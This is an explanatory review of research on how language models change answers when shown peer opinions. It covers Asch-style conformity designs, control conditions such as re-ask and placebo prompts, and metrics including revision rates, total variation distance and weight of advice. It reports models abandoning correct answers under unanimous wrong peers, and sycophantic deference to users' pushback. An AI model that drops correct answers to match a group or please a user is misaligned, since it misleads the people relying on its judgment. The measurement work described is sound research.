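# How AI Models Change Their Answers When Shown Peer Opinions, and How to Separate Social Influence from the Effect of Added Text

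## How peer opinions are tested on a language model, and why a changed answer is ambiguous

Peer influence on a language model is the change in its answer caused by telling it what other people or models answered. It matters most when several models exchange answers while working on one problem, because a model that gives up a correct answer for a popular wrong one can spoil the group's result. Most of the experiments follow the format of social psychology experiments from the 1950s.

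*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical trial. The question was about neural networks. The correct option, C, was that they can use a mix of different activation functions, and option B was that stochastic gradient descent is the only way to train one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had chosen C on its own. For questions of fact, the experimenters kept only those the model had initially answered correctly. A new prompt then told the model it was Participant 7 in an experiment and listed six earlier participants, each with the words "I choose B". The model changed its answer to B.

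The changed answer does not necessarily show that the model gave in to the group. When Zhu and colleagues put the six choices into a single sentence, in which an organiser reported that all the earlier participants had chosen B, the model answered C. The group was just as large and unanimous, and the main difference was that the prompt reported the choice of B once instead of six times. One question is not enough to establish why the model changed its answer, but the two prompts illustrate a difficulty throughout this research. Text that reports other people's answers also lengthens the prompt and repeats an answer, and either could change the model's answer without any social influence.

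The target model is the one whose answers are being tested. The peer context is the text that reports what others answered. The solo answer is the one the target model gives before it receives any peer context.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next after its prompt (all the text it receives). On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter with access to these probabilities can compare those of the letters A to D where the answer belongs, to see how far ahead the leading option is. If a company does not expose the probabilities, the experimenter has to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

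A decoding method turns these probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random, with the probabilities as weights. A setting called temperature adjusts those weights. At 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, lower values favour the most probable token, and 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 60% and B 40%. At temperature 1, a model that answered C the first time will answer B the second time in 40% of cases, even if the prompt contains no peer opinions. Under greedy decoding it will answer C every time, but a shift of just over ten percentage points from C to B will change the answer to B.

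Experiments also differ in whether the model's first answer stays in the prompt. In the one-round format, which Zhu and colleagues used, the model answers alone in one prompt, then gets the question and the peer context in a separate prompt with no record of its first answer. In the two-round format, the first answer stays in the conversation, followed by the peer context and the same question again. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) uses this format. Two rounds are more like a real exchange between models, but they add other influences. Seeing its earlier answer may make the model less likely to change it, and the repeated question may suggest that the answer was wrong.

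### Asch's lines, and two reasons to follow a group

Nearly all of this work is based on a study of college students, Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Asch placed one student in a classroom group and asked each member to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they unanimously named a line that was wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and the student, who sat second to last, heard almost all of their answers before speaking. Across the 123 students tested this way, 36.8% of answers on those 12 rounds were wrong. Of these students, 29 never erred and 6 erred every time.

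A control group of another 37 students judged the same lines by writing their answers on a form, without knowing what their neighbours had put. Only 0.7% of their answers on the same rounds were wrong, and 35 of the 37 made no errors, so carelessness and poor eyesight could not explain why a third of the answers given in the group setting were wrong. Experiments on language models rarely have such a low baseline, because the usual test questions are hard enough that a model changes some answers even without seeing peer opinions.

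However, Asch's control group differed from the main group both in hearing no majority and in not having to speak in public. A student who went along with the group might have believed the others' answers, or might have trusted their own judgment but disliked standing out. Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* gave these possibilities the names researchers still use. Informational influence is accepting what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations, whatever one believes.

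Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by repeating Asch's task with less or more social pressure. In one condition, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Over 24 misleading rounds, they made an average of 5.9 errors in the direction of the group, compared with 7.1 for students who sat face to face. Much of the effect therefore remained when students were nearly anonymous, and Deutsch and Gerard interpreted what remained as largely informational. When students behind partitions were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, which made each person answerable to the rest, errors rose to 12.5. When students first wrote down their own answers on a sheet that nobody would collect, errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. This last finding is a reason not to treat one-round and two-round results as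 interchangeable, although an earlier answer in a model's prompt may not affect the model the way a private note affects a student.

Deutsch and Gerard also remarked that a measuring instrument could change someone's judgment in much the same way as other people do, if past experience had shown it to be reliable. Informational influence therefore does not strictly require a person. With a language model, researchers can put a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Asch could not easily have done this, because participants in his classroom heard the wrong answers from other people.

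### The design reaches language models

Zhu and colleagues tested four families of small open models on factual and opinion questions, with one to nine invented participants answering before the model. In an early control, adding more participants who gave random wrong answers had little effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy, while unanimous participants reduced it steeply. A long prompt full of participants was therefore not enough to produce the effect. But agreement among the participants and repetition of a single answer still rose together, so this control cannot separate their effects.

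At about the same time Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning and language questions. The target model answers each question alone and then under four scripts with six invented peers, who have names such as Mary and John. In two of the scripts the peers simply answer the current question, all correctly or all wrongly. The Trust script puts earlier rounds of discussion in front, in which the peers are right, and then has them give a wrong answer to the question that counts. The Doubt script does the reverse. (The appendix to the paper reports Asch's 37% as the share of people who conformed at least once. It is the share of answers; about three quarters of the people did so.)

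When six peers all gave a wrong answer, with no earlier discussion, GPT-4o got wrong 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues called this figure the conformity rate, but it may include changes that were not conformity. Under the same script, Llama-3.1-8B got wrong 35.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, yet its overall accuracy only fell from 53.0% to 52.5%, so wrong answers must have turned correct about as often as correct ones turned wrong. Because all six peers were wrong, following them could not have produced those corrections, but chance or a reaction against the peers could have. The study's benchmark, BenchForm, had no condition in which the model just answered the same question again, and it sampled OpenAI's models at temperature 0.7, so the published rates do not show how many of the changes were due to chance.

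Newer models still show the effect. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times at each group size, at temperature 1, so that shifts between the two sets of answers could be tested against sampling noise. When ten invented participants chose a word that the model itself had sometimes written, that word's share of the answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. When they chose a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, the answers did not shift. The second result hints that a list of participants does not by itself change the answers, though answers are unlikely to shift much towards an implausible word in any case.

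It is harder to tell which of Deutsch and Gerard's influences is at work. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label cases "informational" when the peers choose a word the model already uses and "normative" when they choose one it never produced, but they use these only as labels for two settings and don't claim that a model feels social pressure. Hu and Qu attribute most of the effect to informational influence. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for normative influence using cues that should be irrelevant. In one condition, a speaker shares only a shirt colour with someone the peers had endorsed in earlier discussions.

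Deference to the user, usually called sycophancy, is a separate effect because the user is the person the model is answering, while peers are third parties. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) makes the same distinction between pressure from human users and pressure from peer models. The two can overlap in practice, because peer answers often appear inside a user's message, and a model could take their inclusion as a hint about what the user wants.

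### What else could have changed the answer

The target model that answers C alone and B after the peer context may have changed its answer for several reasons. If the experimenter samples the answers, chance alone may explain the change. In the two-round format, repeating the question may be enough to change the answer, since people seldom repeat a question when they are happy with the reply. The extra text may also affect the answer, whatever it says, because it lengthens the prompt and separates the question from the answer.

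Six lines that read "The answer is B" may raise the probability of B whoever wrote them, either because the repetition itself favours B or because the model treats the lines as evidence. Researchers need to account for this effect before they can ask what the source adds, whether that source is people, experts or other models. Asch's study is also described so often in writing about psychology that a model's training data very likely included it. A prompt in which one participant after another gives the same wrong answer may evoke the study, and the model may then continue a familiar story or respond to an obvious test.

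### A ladder of conditions

Adding one element at a time can separate most of these explanations. The table lists the conditions in order for a question on which the peers favour B.

| Condition | What the target model receives | What the step from the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Solo answer | The question | Starting point |
| Re-ask control | The same question again, with nothing else added | Chance, plus any effect of a second request |
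| Content-free placebo | Text similar in length and form to the peer context, with no speaker and no support for any option | The effect of added text |
| Unattributed-answer control | "The answer is B", with no speaker | The effect of the asserted answer |
| Attributed answer | "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | The source increment |

Each condition below the first yields a rate of change from the solo answer. A common choice is the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Subtracting each condition's rate from the next one's gives the change added at each step, and these steps add up to the full change under attributed answers. In the one-round format, the re-ask row is a second run of the same prompt, so it measures only chance variation. Greedy decoding removes that variation in the two-round format, and the row then measures the effect of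 the second request.

Hu and Qu built a version of this ladder, and their wording shows how hard it is to change only one thing. When they asked the question again, they told the model to double-check its answer, which already hints at doubt. To control for length, they used six reminders such as "Please review the question carefully", which named no option but encouraged the model to reconsider. For the unattributed answer, they repeated "The answer is X" six times under a heading that mentioned no speaker. For the attributed version, they put "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on before the same words. This adds a source, but it also turns six copies of one line into six apparently separate opinions.

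The source increment can be negative. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, the harmful revision rate was 57.4% with numbered persons and 66.5% with no speaker, an increment of about minus nine points. A positive increment does not establish normative influence, since an expert's answer is better evidence than an anonymous one and a model could give it more weight for that reason alone. The increment also includes any effect of the model recognizing Asch's experiment. Removing the participants removes most of the resemblance to the original study, so a model that reacts to the resemblance will appear to react to the people.

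## Measuring how far an answer has moved

The ladder of conditions compares rates of change, which researchers can measure in several ways. The same answers can look stable by one measure and unstable by another. The simplest measures count changed answers. Finer ones use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which can change substantially before any answer does.

### Counting changed answers

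The flip rate, or revision rate, is the share of questions on which the final answer differs from the solo answer. It counts every change, regardless of which answer was correct or which one the peers gave. A narrower rate counts only flips to the peers' answer, as a share of the questions on which the model's solo answer differed from theirs.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures harmful and beneficial revisions against the correct answer, t. If a₀ is the solo answer and a₁ is the final one, the harmful revision rate is P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t), the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The beneficial revision rate is P(a₁ = t | a₀ ≠ t), the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

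Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then sees its peers' answers, which back a wrong option on every question and already match 10 of its 30 wrong answers. The model changes 14 correct answers, 12 of them to the peers' option. It also corrects 6 wrong answers and changes 3 other wrong answers to the peers' option.

| Measure | Changes counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
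| Flip rate | 23 | All 100 questions | 23% |
| Flips to the peers' answer | 15 | 90 questions on which the model had not already given it | 17% |
| Harmful revision rate | 14 | 70 initially correct answers | 20% |
| Beneficial revision rate | 6 | 30 initially wrong answers | 20% |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 62% even though the harmful and beneficial rates are equal, because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones. In general, the change in accuracy is the beneficial rate times the share of answers that were initially wrong, minus the harmful rate times the share that were initially right.

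The same formula shows that many answers can change while accuracy stays stable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy held almost steady in Weng and colleagues' test, so the model must have corrected about 39% of its initially wrong answers, even though all six peers were wrong.

The different denominators also complicate comparisons between the two rates. Qu and colleagues found a harmful revision rate of 62.9% when all six peers were wrong and 15.6% when the peers disagreed with each other. The beneficial revision rate was 51.5% when all six were right and 32.7% when they disagreed with each other. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but part of the difference may come from the questions. The beneficial rate covers only questions the model first got wrong, which they acknowledge are probably harder.

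Neither rate shows which answers the models switched to. The harmful rate includes switches to wrong options that no peer supported, and neither rate counts switches from one wrong answer to another. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so only the flip rate and the rate of flips to the peers' answer can be measured for them.

### From answers to probabilities

All of these rates count a change only when one option overtakes another. On a two-option question, a drop from 95% to 55% in the probability of the model's original answer does not count as a flip, but a drop from 51% to 49% does.

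A flip rate depends heavily on how many of the test questions a model is unsure about. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows this for pushback from a user, not from peers, but the measurement problem is the same. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged each of 240 short moral stories 21 times before facing any pressure. A user then stated the opposite view, and a control conversation left out only that line. Across ten models, the effect of the line was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had gone against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points over all the stories and 91.7 points on the ten where its verdicts were divided.

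The answer format also affects the measurement. Huang and Zhang tested models with free replies, yes-or-no answers, and lettered options. When the user disputed a verdict without stating the opposite one, the models' rankings differed considerably between formats, with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.63.

With open models, researchers can detect shifts too small to change the answer by reading the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaling them to add up to 1. This assumes that the model would write the most probable letter. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by letting 13 versions of small open models write out their answers. The written letter matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time, except in two models without assistant training, which sometimes wrote no letter. Rescaling hides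 such non-answers. The method also suits only models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the letter probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so measuring them once is not enough.

The simplest measure based on these probabilities is p₁(w) − p₀(w), the shift onto the option w that the peers back. It can reveal differences between conditions with similar flip rates. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a repeated wrong answer with no speaker and a group of named, conversational peers had almost the same harmful revision rate, 66.5% and 66.8%, but the average shift onto the wrong answer was 21 percentage points with no speaker and 29 with the named peers. In a control condition where Hu and Qu only asked the model to double-check, 10.3% of its correct answers became wrong, but the average probability of the option that the peers would have backed fell by 1.5 points, so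 those flips were not part of a general movement towards that option.

### Total variation distance, with an example

The shift onto one option says nothing about the others. Total variation distance covers all of them by adding up the absolute changes in probability and halving the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(o) − q(o)|

Here p and q are the two distributions, and the sum runs over every option o. The sum is halved because it counts each movement of probability twice, once as a loss for one option and once as a gain for another. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no option has a probability above 0 in both.

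Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, prefer total variation distance to the more widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The divergence can be infinite if one distribution gives no probability to an answer that the other allows. This is a problem with small samples, in which an unlikely answer may never appear.

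The following example applies the measures to a question with three options, on which the peers back B.

| Condition | A | B | C | Distance from solo | Shift onto B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Content-free placebo | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| Peers back B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.35 |

After the placebo, A's probability falls by 0.08, and B's and C's rise by 0.04 each. The absolute changes add up to 0.16, and the distance is half that, 0.08. After the peer context, 0.35 moves from A to B. Under greedy decoding the model answers A, A and B in the three conditions, so a flip count would show no effect of the placebo.

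The placebo alone raised B to 0.24, so the shift onto B beyond the placebo is 0.55 − 0.24 = 0.31. Subtracting the placebo condition's distance from the peer condition's distance would give 0.27, which understates the shift. This is because a distance doesn't record which answers gained probability, and half of the probability that moved under the placebo went to C, while none moved to C under the peer condition. Researchers should therefore subtract the shifts onto B, or measure the distance between the placebo and peer conditions directly, which in this example is also 0.31.

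### The same influence on firm and uncertain answers

A difference in probability can still be misleading when models start with different levels of certainty. Yao and colleagues, who studied suggestions that a user makes or passes on, address this by using log probabilities. They define the gap as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, which is ln p(A) − ln p(B) in the example. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap.

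In the example, the gap starts at ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 and ends at ln(0.35/0.55) = −0.45, so the push is 1.70 under the peer context. It is 0.30 under the placebo. If the same peer push acts on a model that starts with probabilities of 0.95 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.01 for C, and C does not change, B rises to only about 0.19. The shift onto B is then 15 percentage points instead of 35, and the answer remains A.

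This matters most when researchers compare models. Yao and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant generally makes its answers firmer. An assistant can therefore change its answer less often than the model it came from, even when a suggestion has as much effect on both. To separate firmness from the effect of suggestions, Yao and colleagues sort the questions into five equal groups by initial gap and compare the effects within each group.

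The push can be large even when almost nothing has changed in practice. If B rises from 0.01% to 0.1% while A stays near certainty, the push is about 2.3, more than in the example, but the model will still almost never answer B. Like the shift, the push ignores movement among the remaining options.

### Distances that appear when nothing has changed

The example used exact probabilities, but some researchers can only sample answers, and two samples from the same distribution rarely match. A model that answers A with a probability of 0.70 might do so 73 times in one batch of 100 and 68 times in the next. When researchers measure the shift onto a fixed option, these errors average out over many questions because they are positive as often as negative. A distance uses absolute values, so errors in either direction increase it, and it is above zero unless the two samples have identical counts.

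For two batches of n answers each from the same distribution, this noise floor, the expected total variation distance between the batches, is roughly Σ √(p(1 − p)/(πn)), where p is each option's probability and the sum runs over the options. For the solo probabilities in the example and batches of 100, it is about 0.065. That is nearly as large as the true distance of 0.08 under the placebo, so a researcher who measured 0.08 with 100 answers per condition would have little reason to think the placebo had any effect. With 1,000 answers per condition, the floor drops to about 0.02.

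Yin, Xu and colleagues (*DefaultShift*, 2026) faced the same problem with image generators. They asked whether a fast model draws, for example, cars in the same mix of colours as the slower model it replaces. In simulations with 64 samples per model and no real difference between the models, the raw distance averaged 0.197. They estimated the noise floor by measuring the distance between two random sets of the slow model's own results. Subtracting this floor reduced the error to 0.008. Some corrected distances are negative, and Yin and colleagues keep them because raising them to zero would make the average too high again.

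They also tried cross-fitting, which uses half of the samples to decide whether each category rose or fell and the other half to measure by how much. The chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they tend to cancel, leaving an error of 0.001.

Reading probabilities directly reduces this problem but does not always remove it. Price and colleagues found that a model running on a server can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, depending on which other requests the server is processing. As they averaged over more repetitions, the measured distance between two set-ups running the same code kept shrinking, while the distance between two that differed levelled off above zero. In a conformity experiment, the distance between two runs of the solo prompt can provide a similar baseline for how much the probabilities vary when the prompt stays the same.

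### One question asked hundreds of times

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou designed their October 2026 study around repeated sampling because they could not read the full probabilities of the frontier models they tested. The models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times in its own words, showing which words it favoured. It then chose between the two words being compared and two fillers with a very different meaning. It did this alone and with groups of one, two, five or ten invented participants, who all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often when alone. Every condition used the same 100 orderings of the four options, so their position could not explain a difference between conditions.

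The main measure, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the conformity shift, is the change in the share of answers that match the participants' word. When that word was already among the model's own favourites, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten, and most of the increase came by five participants. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When ten participants chose a word the model had never written, the average shift was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat similar, and zero if it was far in meaning.

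Some changes were abrupt. In a sentence about hikers climbing towards a view, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when it answered alone. It chose "spectacular" in 9% of trials after one participant had chosen it, and in 99% after two had.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also calculated total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither measure added much, because the models chose a filler option in only 583 of 197,976 trials. When nearly all answers are split between two options, total variation distance is almost the same as the size of the shift. These two values were within 0.02 of each other in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons.

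The direction of the change also matters, because a move away from the group can produce the same distance as a move towards it. When answering alone, one model described a gallery as almost "deserted" in 43% of trials. When ten participants had chosen that word, the model used it in only 2% of trials, so it moved away from the group by a distance of about 0.41.

The design has a small bias because the same solo trials determine which word the participants choose and serve as the baseline. If a model is indifferent between two words, one will come second by chance, and its share will tend to recover in the next batch even without peers. With 100 trials, this adds about four points at most, far too little to explain the main results. A bigger limitation is that the study had no placebo, so its shifts correspond to the 0.35 in the three-option example, not the 0.31.

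### Numerical beliefs and the realised weight

When the answer is a number, researchers can express its movement as a fraction of the distance to the peer's number. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, did this with eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters, asking how confident they were that a claim was true. The realised weight is

λ = (new estimate − prior estimate) / (peer's estimate − prior estimate)

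If a model starts at 50%, is shown a peer's answer of 80% and moves to 65%, it has moved half the distance to the peer's answer, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the model did not move, and 1 means that it adopted the peer's answer. A weight above 1 means that it moved past the peer's answer, and a negative weight means that it moved in the opposite direction.

Dhayalkar wrote a prior estimate into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then added a message from "another participant" with a different figure. Combining seven priors, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims produced 8,820 exchanges per model. To avoid sampling noise, Dhayalkar calculated each new estimate as the average of all possible two-digit answers, weighted by their probabilities. This average is precise but doesn't show how widely the probabilities are spread, so a model that splits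 its probability evenly between 10% and 90% gets the same score as one that puts it all on 50%.

The ratio becomes unstable when the peer and the prior are close, because the denominator approaches zero. Dhayalkar therefore calculated it only where they differed by at least 30 percentage points, which left 5,040 exchanges per model. Researchers who study how people take advice call the same ratio the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one version that drops gaps of less than five units and cuts off every ratio below 0 or above 1. The paper also fits a single weight to all the rounds together, so rounds with small gaps count for little. Cutting off the ratios would have erased Dhayalkar's most striking results, which lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

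Classical theories of consensus assume that people average the opinions they hear. A new estimate should then fall between the model's prior estimate and the peer's. In Dhayalkar's experiment, between 22.3% and 68.3% of the updates fell outside that range, depending on the model. But in a seventh of the exchanges the peer repeated the model's prior, so the range was a single point and almost any movement would fall outside it. The models might also have changed their estimates without seeing a peer's.

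To measure this drift, Dhayalkar replaced the peer's message with "Please reconsider your estimate." A stricter count then included only out-of-range updates that went against the drift. This lowered the share from 68.3% to 38.0% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and from 41.4% to 3.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The stricter count may exclude some real influence, since a peer can push an estimate in the direction it was already drifting, but it shows that the raw figures cannot be treated as a measure of peer influence.

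The same caution applies to the negative weights, which Dhayalkar interprets as active repulsion from the peer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occurred in about 720 (14.3%) of the 5,040 exchanges with large gaps. Every move away from the peer is also an out-of-range update, and only about 330 out-of-range updates remained under the stricter count across all 8,820 exchanges. More than half of the apparent repulsion in this model therefore disappears once drift is taken into account.

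Some of the drift probably occurred because the prior estimates were not the models' own. Huang and Zhang saw something similar when they replayed conversations containing a verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its trials. Most models tended to return to their usual verdict almost regardless of what the user said.

A corrected weight could measure movement from the control estimate instead of from the prior. Suppose a model starts at 50%, moves to 55% when it is only asked to reconsider, and ends at 52% when it is shown a peer's answer of 20%. The raw weight is (52 − 50)/(20 − 50), or about −0.07, which looks like a small move away from the peer. The corrected weight is (52 − 55)/(20 − 50) = 0.10, a small move towards the peer.

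Dhayalkar then used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents, each hearing from one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. The connectivity of the network explained essentially none of the variation in the average final belief. The model's own drift and the wording of the messages mattered much more. With four of the eight models, most or all of the populations came to believe false claims. The results were similar in groups of 12 real agents, where changing the network moved final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. However, these updates include drift, and Dhayalkar did not run a population whose agents were only asked to reconsider in each round, so some populations might have reached the same false belief without hearing from one another.

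### Free-text answers and the model that judges them

Open-ended answers have no option letters to count or numbers to subtract, so researchers need another model to measure the change. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They took multiple-choice questions but asked models to answer in one to three sentences, so they knew both the correct answer and the wrong one that the peers supported.

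Guerra and colleagues used an entailment classifier, a model trained to estimate whether one text implies another, to estimate how strongly each final answer supported the peers' wrong claim. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the average probability rose from 14.3% with no peers to 32.5% when all the peers were wrong. It was still 13.7% when all the peers were correct, so part of the score may be classifier error. The measure also covers only one wrong claim, so it can miss an answer that has become wrong in some other way.

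Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether an answer has switched between the correct and the wrong claim. It converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so texts with similar meanings get high scores. On the same questions, similarity to the correct answer rose slightly when the model saw peers giving wrong answers, from 0.363 to 0.385, even as support for the wrong claim more than doubled. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using similar techniques, also rose. Correct and wrong options for the same question often share a topic and much of their wording, which probably explains why an answer can become more similar to both.

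Researchers can also ask a language model to grade the answers. This can capture partial changes and unexpected errors, but the peer context may influence the judge as well. Guerra and colleagues tested this by having judges rate the truthfulness of the same answer twice on a scale from 1 to 5, first with only the question and the answer (the blind condition) and then with the peers' responses included (the informed condition). Since the answer was identical, any systematic difference between the ratings had to come from the judge.

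Six models judged answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. When Mistral-7B was shown the peer context, it tended to give higher ratings if the peers were all correct and lower ratings if they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no change. Guerra and colleagues estimated the effect at +0.64 for Mistral and −0.33 for Gemma, in units of their statistical model rather than points on the rating scale. An experimenter who showed the peer context to Mistral would therefore overestimate how much wrong peers harmed the answers, and one who showed it to Gemma would underestimate the harm. On two other benchmarks, Qwen's ratings shifted in the same direction as Mistral's.

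Hiding the peers removes this problem but does not make the ratings accurate. The four open judges agreed only weakly in the blind condition, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Guerra and colleagues also asked them to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. The right ones averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, so a complete switch from a right answer to a wrong one would lower the average rating by only about 1.6 points. When the judges could see the correct answer, the difference was 3.3 points.

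## Answers that change when the model is only asked again

Some of the changes in these experiments would have happened without any peers. Dhayalkar's models drifted when a message only asked them to reconsider, and multiple-choice answers can change this way too. The re-ask control measures how often this happens, but its result combines three effects. Identical calls vary randomly, the new request may hint that the earlier answer was wrong, and seeing its own earlier answer usually makes the model less likely to change it.

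### Three causes, measured separately

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these effects with GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They first asked each question three times in separate, identical calls. They then showed the model each of the 594 answers as its previous answer and asked for a new one. This request had two versions, which differed only in whether the last sentence told the model to answer the question again or to reconsider it.

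| What the model received | How often two answers differed |
|---|---|
| The question alone, in identical calls | 22.4% |
| The question, its earlier answer and a request to answer again | 8.8% |
| The question, its earlier answer and a request to reconsider | 16.7% |

The 22.4% is surprising because Hao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main experiments, which should have made the answers repeatable. The small server-side variations that Price and colleagues found may partly explain it. GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning before it answered, so one different word early on could lead to a different conclusion. Some models vary much less. When five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, they disagreed on only 67, while five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048.

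Averages can hide this variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others. Repeating the judging with nothing changed moved the overall score by about a point but altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes. A conformity experiment that tracks individual outcomes would count all of these changes.

Seeing its earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it when asked again. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it ignored its first answer, its second would differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Huang and Zhang call this a memoryless redraw and use it as a baseline for how often models change a moral verdict when nobody has objected to it. On stories where a model's own verdicts varied, placing a verdict without a rationale in the conversation reduced changes to 53% of the redraw rate,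 and including a written rationale reduced them to about 40% of that rate.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how hiding a model's first answer affects how often it changes that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt gave advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was withheld, and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Averaged over the three advice conditions, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was withheld.

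A model's new answer depends on how the earlier answer is labelled, as well as on whether it is shown. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) took debates between copies of a model and swapped the text labelled as the model's own previous response with the text labelled as a peer's. Across three open models, labelling a text as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model chose the answer in it over the rival answer by 2 to 4. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

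This probably explains most of the fall from 22.4% to 8.8% in Hao and colleagues' test, though the request to answer again changed the prompt too. The rise from 8.8% to 16.7% is easier to explain because only the final instruction differed. Asking the model to reconsider nearly doubled the number of changes, though the prompt contained no new information about the question.

A re-ask control therefore needs to give the same instruction as the peer condition and match it in whether the earlier answer is shown. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of debates between ten agents, the control agents receive the same revision prompt as the debaters, including their own previous answer, but no peer responses. The paper acknowledges that the prompt may itself cause revisions, but argues that this does not affect comparisons because every condition shares it. That holds only if the prompt has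 the same effect with and without peer responses, and a request to reconsider may well have more effect when the model also sees a rival answer.

### Five copies of GPT-4o, with and without peers

Hao and colleagues' main experiment applies the control to answers from real peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently. The experimenters kept the questions on which the copies disagreed and for which they had second-round data. This left 1,040 questions and, with five agents each, 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each pair then went through three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer:

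- In the self-reflection condition, the agent saw its own answer and a request to reconsider.
- In the stance-only condition, it also saw the answers of the four other agents.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

| Condition | Answers changed | Individual accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
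| Self-reflection | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Stance-only | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed when the model was asked again without seeing any peers' answers. In the stance-only condition, 47% changed, so the peers' answers added about 10 percentage points. A study with only this condition would have reported the 47% without showing how much of it came from re-asking.

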